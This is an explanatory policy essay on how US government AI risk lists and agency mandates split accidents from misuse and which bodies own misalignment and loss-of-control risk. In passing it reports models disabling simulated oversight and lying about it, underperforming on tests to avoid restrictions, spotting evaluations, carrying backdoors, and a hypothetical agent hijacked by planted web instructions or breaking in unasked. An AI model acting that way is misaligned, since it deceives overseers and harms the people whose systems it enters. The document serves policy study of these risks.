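# How government risk lists that combine AI accidents with misuse decide which agencies are responsible for misalignment

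## Accident, misuse and responsibility for a risk in government

Governments keep lists of the dangers they expect to deal with. A list may be a national risk register, an agency's founding mandate, a definition in a statute or a guideline for a testing laboratory. These lists group dangers under headings, and in recent years governments have added artificial intelligence to many of them. Some lists put unintended harm under the same heading as deliberate attack, and some mention only attack. The heading may influence which public body has to deal with a danger, what that body spends and what it tests, or it may only record what a legislature or minister had already decided.

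An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could break into a hospital's network and copy patient records for different reasons. A criminal might have ordered it to. A billing company might have been using the agent for routine work when the agent read a web page and followed instructions an attacker had planted there. Or the company might have asked for a set of overdue invoices, and the agent reached a login page and bypassed it without anyone telling it to break in.

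The hospital loses the same records every time, and its technicians might find much the same traces in the logs. The terms for the three causes differ, though. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. The ordered break-in is misuse, and so is the hijacked one, because the attacker meant the harm even though the billing company did not. An *accident* is harm from an AI system that neither its developer, its operator nor an attacker intended. Only the uninstructed break-in qualifies. (US agencies adopted a term of their own for serious events of roughly this kind in October 2026, "control incident".)

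*Misalignment* describes a system that pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and operators did not intend, like the agent that went round the login page. Not every accident involves misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish it from "pure malfunctions". By that distinction, an agent that wipes a database because of an ordinary software bug causes an accident without being misaligned.

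*Loss of control* means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. If the billing company notices the break-in and shuts the agent down, it has had an accident but kept control, whereas it has lost control if the agent has copied itself to other machines and the shutdown fails. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but a person could also build or instruct a system to escape oversight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An office that handles only accidents would therefore miss the cases that begin as misuse.

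Definitions of loss of control also differ in how severe the event must be. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition and proposed degrees instead, from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An agency whose mandate used a narrow definition like Bengio and colleagues' would not be responsible for the hospital case, but one whose mandate used the senators' wording probably would be.

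### How researchers sort AI risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the already usual split between accident and misuse too narrow. By misuse they meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and by accident they meant systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They added *structure*, meaning the incentives and competitive pressures under which people build and use a technology. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new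 chief executive.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about attention bears most directly on government. They argued that people who think in terms of misuse and accident look at the last step before the harm and favor measures aimed at it. When they think of misuse, they focus on the motives and access of a malicious individual, and when they think of accidents, on the patience, competence or caution of an engineer. The category also influences whom they consult. Those worried about misuse drew lessons from biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, while those worried about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe based their argument on examples and did not study how any agency had behaved.

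Negligence is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the post to mean that much of the danger may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall somewhere between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that calling something an accident could still imply plenty of blame when a company has put a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The billing company might well be negligent if it gave its agent far more access than invoicing requires. The break-in is still an accident by the definition used here, but calling it one doesn't settle whether the company is to blame.

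The grouping with the widest official backing comes from Bengio and colleagues. Their series of reports began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and their advisory panel has nominees from countries and international organisations, more than 30 in total. They divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control and "reliability challenges" such as fabricated information and flawed code. Because they reserve loss of control for severe scenarios, the uninstructed break-in would count as a reliability problem unless nobody could bring the agent under control. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so their statement that systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control predates the agent incidents of 2026. Their "systemic risks" are the effects of wide adoption, such as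 those on jobs. The EU's AI Act instead uses the phrase for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The researchers could code 1,480 of these risks by cause. The frameworks attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. For the other 21%, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction of the two (the figures are rounded). By intent, 35% of risks were intentional, 35% were unintentional and the rest were unspecified.

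These figures count how often writers describe a risk and don't measure how likely or severe it is. The team has not yet checked whether outside coders would sort the risks the same way. The term "intentional" could also mislead anyone drafting a government list. The database applies it to any risk that is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including an AI system's goal. An agent that gets round a login page to fetch invoices would arguably count as AI-caused and intentional. An official who read "intentional" as "criminal" would assign this risk to the wrong office.

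The repository's second scheme sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into 24 subdomains. Based on the subdomain descriptions, the three versions of the hospital break-in fall into three different subdomains. The shares below come from an earlier edition with 65 frameworks, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024).

| Cause of the break-in | Term | Subdomain in the repository | Frameworks that cover it |
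|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal ordered it | Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 57% |
| An attacker tricked the agent | Misuse | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% |
| Nobody told the agent to | Accident, through misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% |

Nearly half the frameworks had a place for misalignment. Laws and policies may have a different balance. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to match more than 950 governance documents to such categories. Security vulnerabilities and attacks were among the three most covered subdomains, while misaligned goals were in neither the top three nor the bottom three. The ranking is rough. Another of the top three was "governance failure",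 and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model did not understand that category well enough.

In an older count from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of reported incidents were tagged as intentionally caused. Most of the malicious ones involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The 51% figure may partly reflect who reports incidents, since fraud victims have a reason to come forward, while a company whose AI agent did something unintended may prefer to say nothing.

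### Risk owners and three kinds of list

In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, a risk register records the owners of risks, along with priorities and mitigation plans. In government, a *risk owner* is the body that must assess a risk, plan for it and answer for failures. A laboratory that only publishes research on a risk is not its owner, and neither is a ministry that only mentions the risk in a strategy.

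When someone orders an AI agent to break into a system, police forces and cybersecurity agencies are the obvious candidates to take responsibility, since they already deal with computer crime. A cybersecurity agency can also handle an agent hijacked through a planted web page, by treating the page as one more method of attack. When an agent breaks in without being instructed to, there is no offender to pursue, and repairing the login page doesn't change the agent's tendency to break in. A health regulator, a data protection authority and whoever supervises AI developers could each argue, with some justification, that the main part of the problem was someone else's responsibility.

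Kinza Yasar wrote in the trade publication TechTarget in 2026 that security threats are easier to "assign ownership to" because they fit existing regulatory and national security frameworks. She contrasted them with bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, and the same contrast can be drawn with an AI agent that acts unasked. She also reported on an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, who put the main responsibility for reducing AI risks on developers, regulators and standards bodies, which leaves open which regulator should be responsible.

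Risk lists can treat AI accidents and misuse in three ways. A *combined list* puts both under one heading, such as "AI-related cyber incidents, deliberate or accidental". A *misuse-only list* names deliberate threats, such as those from hostile states, terrorists and criminals, and leaves accidents out. A *separate list* gives accidents or loss of control their own heading. Outside the US, UK and EU, a 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI goes furthest in separating them. It lists misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks as four types, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment, but it is a research agenda and does not assign duties to agencies.

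Even in an official list, a heading may have little effect on what an agency does. An agency with a combined list can be formally responsible for accidents and still spend its whole budget on misuse. If its statute is broad enough, an agency can also study accidents when its list covers only misuse.

### Capability tests and propensity tests

A *capability test* measures what an AI system can do when someone asks or pushes it to. In the hospital example, testers would build a copy of the network, order the agent to break in and record how often it succeeds. A *propensity test* measures what the system tends to do without being asked. Testers would give the agent the invoicing job, include a weak login page that it will encounter, say nothing about breaking in and count how often it breaks in anyway.

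For misuse, a capability test can be enough because the criminal supplies the intent. The owner of the risk mainly needs to know what the agent could do for a criminal who asked, and whether safeguards would stop it. A misaligned agent would cause harm without being asked. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and the opportunity. They say that capability alone is not sufficient. A reliable finding that an agent *cannot* break in would reassure the owner of either risk. If the agent can break in, the owner of the misuse risk should act, but the owner of the misalignment risk still needs to find out whether the other two conditions hold.

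Some invented figures show how far apart the two measurements can be. Agent A succeeds in 90% of the break-ins it attempts, but attempts one unasked in only 1 of every 100,000 ordinary jobs. Agent B succeeds in 30%, but attempts one unasked in 1 of every 100 jobs. Over a million jobs, A would make 10 unasked attempts and cause 9 accidental break-ins, while B would make 10,000 attempts and cause 3,000. On a capability test, A would appear three times as dangerous as B, which is correct if a criminal is using them, but the hospital is at far greater risk from B when it works unsupervised.

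Propensity is harder to measure, partly because the test itself can alter the behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Because the instructions pushed the models so strongly, the result is better evidence of what they could do than of what they would do in ordinary use. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Capability scores can be distorted in a related way. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions, so an agency that tests only capability may still need to know something about propensity before it can trust the scores.

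Stix and colleagues think that capabilities and propensities are both too poorly understood to rely on for now. They want governments to focus instead on where an organisation deploys a system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. That advice affects who is responsible for the risk, because a central testing laboratory can study a model, but a hospital and its regulator decide what an agent there is permitted to do.

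### Do the lists cause anything?

The claim under test is that the wording of a risk list helps to decide who deals with misalignment, and whether anyone does. It runs in steps:

1. Officials name a danger by who causes it. "AI-enabled cyberattacks", for instance, presupposes an attacker.
2. An agency whose powers match that description takes the danger on. In this example it is an agency that fights attackers.
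3. Money follows, and the agency hires people and builds tests for the danger as described. For ordered attacks those are mostly capability tests.
4. The results go to whoever drafts the next list. The drafters have several years of figures on ordered break-ins and almost none on uninstructed ones, so attackers get more space and accidents get less.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about attention and expertise supports the early steps, as does a table of countermeasures in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). The table lists six countermeasures against intentional harm, including identity checks on customers, stronger cybersecurity and governing AI as a dual-use technology. It lists two against unintentional harm: better accountability mechanisms and analysis of why incidents happened. An agency equipped to counter intentional harm would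 not necessarily be good at the measures against unintentional harm. Chin also observes that "threat modelling", a routine exercise in security work, implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none. Staff trained in threat modelling will tend to begin by asking who the adversary is.

The feedback in step 4 has only indirect support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic AI risks as coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure. One would expect this if agencies had been measuring what their lists named, but equally if propensity were hard to measure.

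The rival claim is that statute, budgets and politics decide which agency is responsible for a risk, and that the list records the result. On this account, the cybersecurity agency deals with AI-enabled attacks because a legislature gave it powers over computer crime long before anyone worried about AI agents, and because it had spare staff or a minister who wanted action. The list's heading was then written to match. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give this claim some support. When they discuss why governments fail to correct the incentives behind accidents, they name regulators' lack of resources and competency as the biggest obstacle, and rewording a list would not fix that. Yasar's TechTarget article also partly supports the claim. She noted that a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models came after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit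 software flaws at unprecedented speed. If alarm at those reports led to the order, it can be explained without a risk list.

A third possibility is that the available evidence shaped both the list and the division of labour. Fraud and hacking have produced victims and case files, while loss of control was, until recently, mostly confined to laboratory experiments and forecasts. Drafters and budget officials could have looked at that record and separately decided to put attackers first.

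All these accounts predict that a misuse-only list will usually sit beside an agency that works only on misuse, so finding such a pair proves little. The order of events is better evidence. If officials reworded a heading while the agency's statute and budget stayed the same, and its tests then changed, the wording probably contributed to the change. If staff and money moved before the heading changed, that supports the rival claim. An agency that runs propensity tests under a misuse-only list shows that the list did not bind it, and an agency that has never looked for accidents, although its list names them, shows that a heading is not enough. Officials' stated reasons are also evidence, but they need caution, because an official who declines a task on the grounds that the mandate covers only "threats" may be giving the real reason or a convenient one. Changes of government are the hardest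 cases to interpret because they can bring new wording, new money and new people within a few months of each other.

The same three questions apply to each government document. Which named body, if any, has a duty to assess loss of control, plan for it and answer for failures? How much money or staff does the government commit to addressing harm that nobody intended? Does anyone measure what AI systems do unasked, or only what they can do on request?

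## American risk lists, 2023 to early 2025

Most US risk lists from this period go back to *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A president can use an executive order to give federal agencies tasks and deadlines, but only Congress can appropriate new money, and a later president can revoke the order at once.

### Loss of control inside a definition

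The order's main list of AI dangers is in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The definition includes three examples of how a model might pose such a risk: by making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

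The order's definition groups weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control under "serious risk", although a system can evade control without anyone intending it to. The definition also doesn't specify who does the evading, so it covers both a misaligned agent that hides its actions from its operator and a company that uses a model to deceive its inspectors. The next sentence of the order suggests a human culprit, because it counts a model as dual-use even if safeguards try to prevent "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities".

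The definition also treats loss of control as a matter of performance, listing evasion of oversight beside weapons design as a task a model might perform well. An official applying the definition would naturally choose a capability test, which measures how well the model can evade its monitors. The wording does not require a test of the model's propensity to do so.

Elsewhere, Biden's order defined red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws by acting as adversaries, broadly enough to cover "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. Two of its assignments to agencies were narrower. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had to launch work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". The Energy Department had to build tools to evaluate whether models could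 produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. These assignments repeated the order's concerns about weapons and cyberattacks but omitted evading human control, although NIST's separate task of writing red-teaming guidelines for developers was broad enough to include it.

Companies had the closest thing to a duty concerning loss of control. Biden instructed Commerce to make developers of the largest models report their red-team results. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". An AI system that copies itself is harder to shut down, so Commerce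 could receive some evidence about loss of control. But a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it, and the reporting section did not specify what Commerce should do about an alarming result.

### Who was to test for which danger

A year later, the Biden administration explicitly included accidents in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* of 24 October 2024. The memorandum attributes AI risks to sources including "deliberate misuse and accidents". It defines AI safety as reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". Like the order, it combines accidents and misuse in one list, but its wording is much clearer.

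It also divided the testing of advanced models among agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to continue work begun under the order, would lead most unclassified tests, and other agencies would run classified ones.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | What the classified tests were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency, within 120 days | How far AI systems, "if misused", could accelerate offensive operations |
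| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, which was to seek the capability within 120 days | Models' capacity to "generate or exacerbate" these risks |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute to draw up a roadmap within 210 days; Energy to start a pilot within 270 | Models' capacity to generate or exacerbate "deliberate" threats |
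| System autonomy | AI Safety Institute | No agency named | |

The memorandum's public text assigned classified testing to an agency for each of these dangers except system autonomy, the entry closest to loss of control. But the other dangers were not all covered much more fully. The Energy Department led both classified and unclassified nuclear testing, so nuclear risk had no second agency either, and classified work on chemical and biological threats was to begin with only a roadmap and a pilot. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may assign more of this work.

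The need for classified data may explain the gap. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers may have to compare its answers with secret weapons data. They can usually find out whether an agent copies itself or deceives its monitor without state secrets, so a civilian laboratory may be enough. Still, the arrangement made autonomy testing depend on one new office. If the Institute lost staff or changed direction, the National Security Agency would still have its own reasons to test for cyber threats, but the memorandum named no other agency to continue the work on autonomy.

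The Institute's first assignment also focused on capabilities. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it was to seek to test at least two advanced models before their release. The tests would measure whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models with such abilities. A clause on other risks would have allowed, but didn't require, the Institute to give a model ordinary work and watch for uninstructed behaviour. The memorandum also required the Institute to issue guidance on five topics, none of which mentioned autonomy or accidents. The topics included measuring weapons and cyber capabilities, dealing with harassment and impersonation, and preventing malicious or improper use.

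This made the Institute responsible for assessing loss of control, but not fully responsible for the risk. It had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether mitigation was necessary, and how adequate the test methods were. It also had to pass warnings to developers. The public text didn't require it to plan for or respond to an AI system that people couldn't stop.

The memorandum assigned responsibility for unintended harm most clearly in its rules for the government's own AI. The head of each national security agency had to "monitor, assess, and mitigate" risks tied directly to that agency's development and use of AI. The Biden administration listed nine kinds of risk, including unintended risks to life or property and poor performance. Deliberate manipulation and misuse had its own entry, so the list covered both accidents and misuse but kept them separate.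 Each agency was also to have a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for managing the risks. If an AI agent working for the Defense Department bypassed a login page without being asked to, an identifiable official would have had to deal with it, but the memorandum named no equivalent official for the hospital's billing company.

### Where the NIST guidelines put accidents

The period's clearest misuse-only list is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft guideline for developers also known as NIST AI 800-1. Its glossary defines misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". A note to the section on scope adds that the document "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". The second draft (2025) repeats that sentence in a footnote.

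The Institute also changed how it treated the order's words about evading human control between the two drafts. In July 2024 its examples of misuse included models that "aid deception and obfuscation". This settled the order's ambiguity by treating deception as something a person does with a model. In January 2025 the Institute dropped the phrase from its examples, which now consisted of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful content such as sexual abuse imagery. It added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on evasion. Both drafts quote the order's full definition in a footnote.

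Developers following AI 800-1 first write "threat profiles", each of which identifies a threat actor, the tasks that actor would have to complete and the help a model could give. Next they measure the relevant capabilities, adjusting prompts or retraining the model to get its best performance. A red team then tries to defeat the safeguards. A company that followed these steps for an AI billing agent would learn a good deal about how a criminal could misuse it, but little about whether it would break into systems unasked, because that risk involves no threat actor to profile.

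The order did not require the Institute to exclude accidents. NIST had to produce guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models", which could easily have included them. The memorandum's guidance topics don't explain the choice either, because the memorandum came three months after the first draft. White House drafters may even have based those topics on work the Institute was already doing. The memorandum did name accidents as a source of risk, but the Institute still excluded them from its second draft 12 weeks later. This suggests that a heading in a more senior document does not by itself change what an agency writes, although 12 weeks is a short time and the memorandum's own guidance topics concentrated on misuse.

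The narrow scope has a reasonable defence. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, commented on the second draft. It accepted that one document could not practically cover every type of risk and thanked the Institute for stating the limit openly (CDT 2025). It also stressed that leaving risks out should not deter developers from dealing with them. But dividing risks among documents works only if another document covers accidents. The Institute referred readers to NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework and a companion volume on generative AI, among other guidance.

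That companion, NIST AI 600-1, is the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use systems producing text, images and other content. The final version, from July 2024, lists twelve risks:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents confidently
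- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which concerns how people and AI systems interact
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come with third-party data, models or software

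This list combines accidents with misuse, sometimes under a single heading. Information integrity, for instance, covers both the "unintentional" spread of falsehoods and deliberate disinformation. Confabulation, another heading, is usually an accident. No heading covers loss of control or accidents in general.

Three months earlier, NIST's April 2024 draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* profile had included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" in its entry on human-AI configuration. The same entry included "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans". As evidence, NIST cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and standard safety techniques failed to remove the behaviour.

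In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit based in Oxford, proposed six additional risks, including accidents and loss of control as separate entries. They described accidents as "distinct from misuse". They also objected that NIST's "human-AI configuration" category combined problems as different as people's aversion to automation and models' capacity to deceive.

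One reason they gave was that an organisation can benefit from limiting the overlap between headings when it uses a list to assign risk owners, the individuals accountable for managing a risk. The point applies equally to agencies.

NIST added neither entry, so the final version still had twelve risks. NIST also removed misalignment from the description of human-AI configuration, which then mostly covered people treating AI as human, distrusting it, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. Dropping misalignment made the heading more coherent, as Murray and colleagues wanted, but they had asked for separate entries instead.

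NIST said the profile covered risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". It didn't name misalignment as one of these speculative risks, though many officials would have seen it as one in 2024. This supports the view that the available evidence shapes the lists, but it doesn't fully explain why NIST kept weapons and dropped misalignment. NIST justified the weapons heading partly by what generative AI might do "in the future", while reporting that, in recent research on biological attacks, language models had given minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. The order doesn't fully explain the choice either, because it had named both weapons and the evasion of human control.

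In a footnote to the final profile, NIST offered organisations an optional way to sort the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse by humans and effects on society. It put human-AI configuration under misuse, although Murray and colleagues had assigned the same heading to users without malicious intent. A company that divided work by these categories might make the team that deals with attackers responsible for a nurse's over-reliance on a chatbot.

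A developer who followed AI 800-1's reference to AI 600-1 would find entries for false output, bias and leaks of personal data, but none for an agent that acts against its instructions.

### A separate heading for unintended failure

Agencies responsible for infrastructure wrote a different kind of list, which separated accidents from misuse. The Homeland Security Department's April 2024 guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure distinguish attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. A billing agent that breaks into a hospital network unasked would fit in the third category. The Energy Department's analysis of AI in energy infrastructure also gave unintended failure its own heading.

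Agencies already had a duty to assess the risks under this heading before it was published. In October 2023 Biden instructed federal regulators of critical infrastructure, and the departments responsible for each sector, to assess AI risks within 90 days and at least yearly after that. They were to consider how AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks", and how to reduce those vulnerabilities. Homeland Security published its headings about six months later, so in this case the list looks more like a record of an existing assignment than its cause.

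The assignment was also organised by sector. A department responsible for hospitals would ask how AI might disrupt them, but it would have no particular reason to investigate why a model that companies use in many sectors tends to bypass login pages, and it might lack the expertise.

Biden's order also gave the national security adviser and the White House budget director 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate steps to make all or part of them mandatory. For guidelines completed at the end of April 2024, that period ended in late December, less than four weeks before Biden left office.

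As for money, the order's section on infrastructure named no sum. Even the Energy Department's testing programme depended on "available appropriations".

The Energy Department is the clearest example of how little a separate heading for unintended failure did to get it tested. The department's analysis separated unintended failure from hostile uses, but the order directed its new evaluation tools at dangerous outputs, "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". A year later the memorandum assigned it tests for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks. Neither document required the department to test how often an AI system in a power grid fails or exceeds its instructions when nobody is attacking it. The Biden administration told eight agencies, including Energy and Homeland Security, to prioritize research on the reliability of AI systems, but only "as appropriate",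 and it made no single agency responsible for the results.

The separate heading for loss of control came with people to assess the risk and a possible route to regulation, but no dedicated funds or tests. The memorandum's combined list arguably did more to address that risk, because it assigned autonomy testing to a named laboratory.

### What the revocation removed

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The definition that placed evasion of human control beside weapons and cyberattacks lost its force, as did the instruction that Commerce collect companies' test results, including any on self-replication. The yearly infrastructure assessments and the plan to make the guidelines mandatory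 also lost their basis in the order.

Revoking the order didn't in itself cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document, although it had borrowed the order's definitions. NIST's published profile was voluntary and could remain available without the order. The Institute also remained in place until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a new mandate.

Work on the misuse guideline, AI 800-1, also continued. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had released the second draft on 15 January, five days before the revocation of Biden's order. NIST (2025) updated its page about the draft on 4 February and kept comments open until 15 March. The guideline did not depend on the order alone, because the Institute had also cited Biden's memorandum and a statute, the National AI Initiative Act.

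For a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, whose definition included evading human control, the government was still asking for comments on a guideline that excluded accidents. The wording of the two lists doesn't explain why the order was cancelled and the guideline wasn't. Trump revoked the whole order, including its provisions on weapons and cyberattack, while the guideline was a voluntary draft backed by a statute.

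## The US federal AI testing centre since 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office stayed inside NIST and continued to test advanced models. This is a rare case in which officials rewrote a risk list but kept the body that worked from it.

### From autonomy to "demonstrable risks"

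The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre six tasks. Five were to write security guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards, compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, coordinate testing with other agencies, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The sixth, which was closest to the Institute's old job, was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Those tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

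Lutnick's list kept the cyber, chemical and biological testing that Biden's memorandum had assigned to the Institute, but it left out system autonomy, the danger closest to loss of control. The memorandum's public text had not assigned autonomy testing to any other agency, so no agency was still named to do it.

The phrase "such as" left the centre free to test for other risks. The word "demonstrable" was harder to satisfy, because someone has to demonstrate a risk before it qualifies. The centre was one of the few public bodies with enough access to unreleased American models to do that. By 2025 researchers had already shown models disabling oversight in laboratory experiments. The Commerce Department gave no rule for deciding whether those experiments counted as a demonstration, so officials could have accepted them or dismissed them as artificial.

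The task concerning adversaries' systems included searching for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model act differently when a particular trigger appears. Testers looking for one have to check whether a model does things its user never requested, which comes close to a propensity test. But the task covers only foreign systems, and a planted backdoor is misuse. The task would therefore cover a Chinese model built to send hospital records abroad, but not an American model that sent them somewhere because its training had gone wrong.

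Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old office as devoted to understanding and defining the risks inherent in AI systems, and the new one as more interested in the potential of commercial AI. Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the continuation of the Institute's "core mission". The group was largely right about misuse, since the Institute had already left accidents out of both drafts of its main guideline for developers. But the change did cut back on autonomy, at least on paper.

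In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented the centre's five focus areas to its advisory committee:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favor of US AI
- tracking competition between the US and China
- supporting the secure deployment of US AI
- protecting US AI from adversaries

None of the five mentions unintended behaviour. Secure deployment could include it, although most of the agent work that NIST described under that heading concerned attackers. The centre had also asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents, including how operators could restrict and monitor what an agent can access, and received about 400 submissions. Such limits would help against both hijacked and misaligned agents. Apollo Research used the consultation to recommend faster work on misalignment evaluations, including ways to deal with models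 that detect when they are being tested. Outsiders could thus raise misalignment as a security issue, but the centre had no obligation to take it up.

Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, came slightly closer to combining accidents with misuse. Its cybersecurity profile for AI lists "unexpected or inaccurate results" alongside adversarial attacks and unauthorised access among the challenges of protecting a company's AI systems. The profile is therefore a small combined list, written by people who mainly work on security.

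### The AI Action Plan and the research on control

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the centre was renamed, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. By NIST's count, the plan recommended more than 90 actions, over 25 of which named NIST. The centre was to build and maintain national security evaluations, support the science of measuring AI models, and study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". "Alignment" here meant agreement with a government's views. The plan also called for guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and for a revision of NIST's risk management framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of the actions NIST listed for itself or the centre concerned AI systems that act against their operators' wishes.

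The White House plan said that DARPA, the military's research agency, was to lead a technology programme on "AI Interpretability, Control, & Robustness" with the centre and the National Science Foundation. The White House, quoted by Breaking Defense, said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake". Curl, who sorted the plan's tasks by agency, also lists the Defense Department as the coordinator of AI hackathons and a partner of the centre on AI security. Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS called the research programme "great to see" and hoped it would expand to problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between several agents.

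The programme became AI Forge, and its guide for university teams discusses misalignment far more directly than the centre's mandate does. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". It describes many AI failures as "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs. Goal misspecification occurs when the training objective doesn't capture what people wanted, for example when developers reward a billing agent for every invoice it recovers, however it does so. Goal misgeneralization occurs when something a model learned in training works there but goes badly wrong in a new situation. A billing agent trained only on open test pages might learn to treat every page as open to it, including the hospital's login page.

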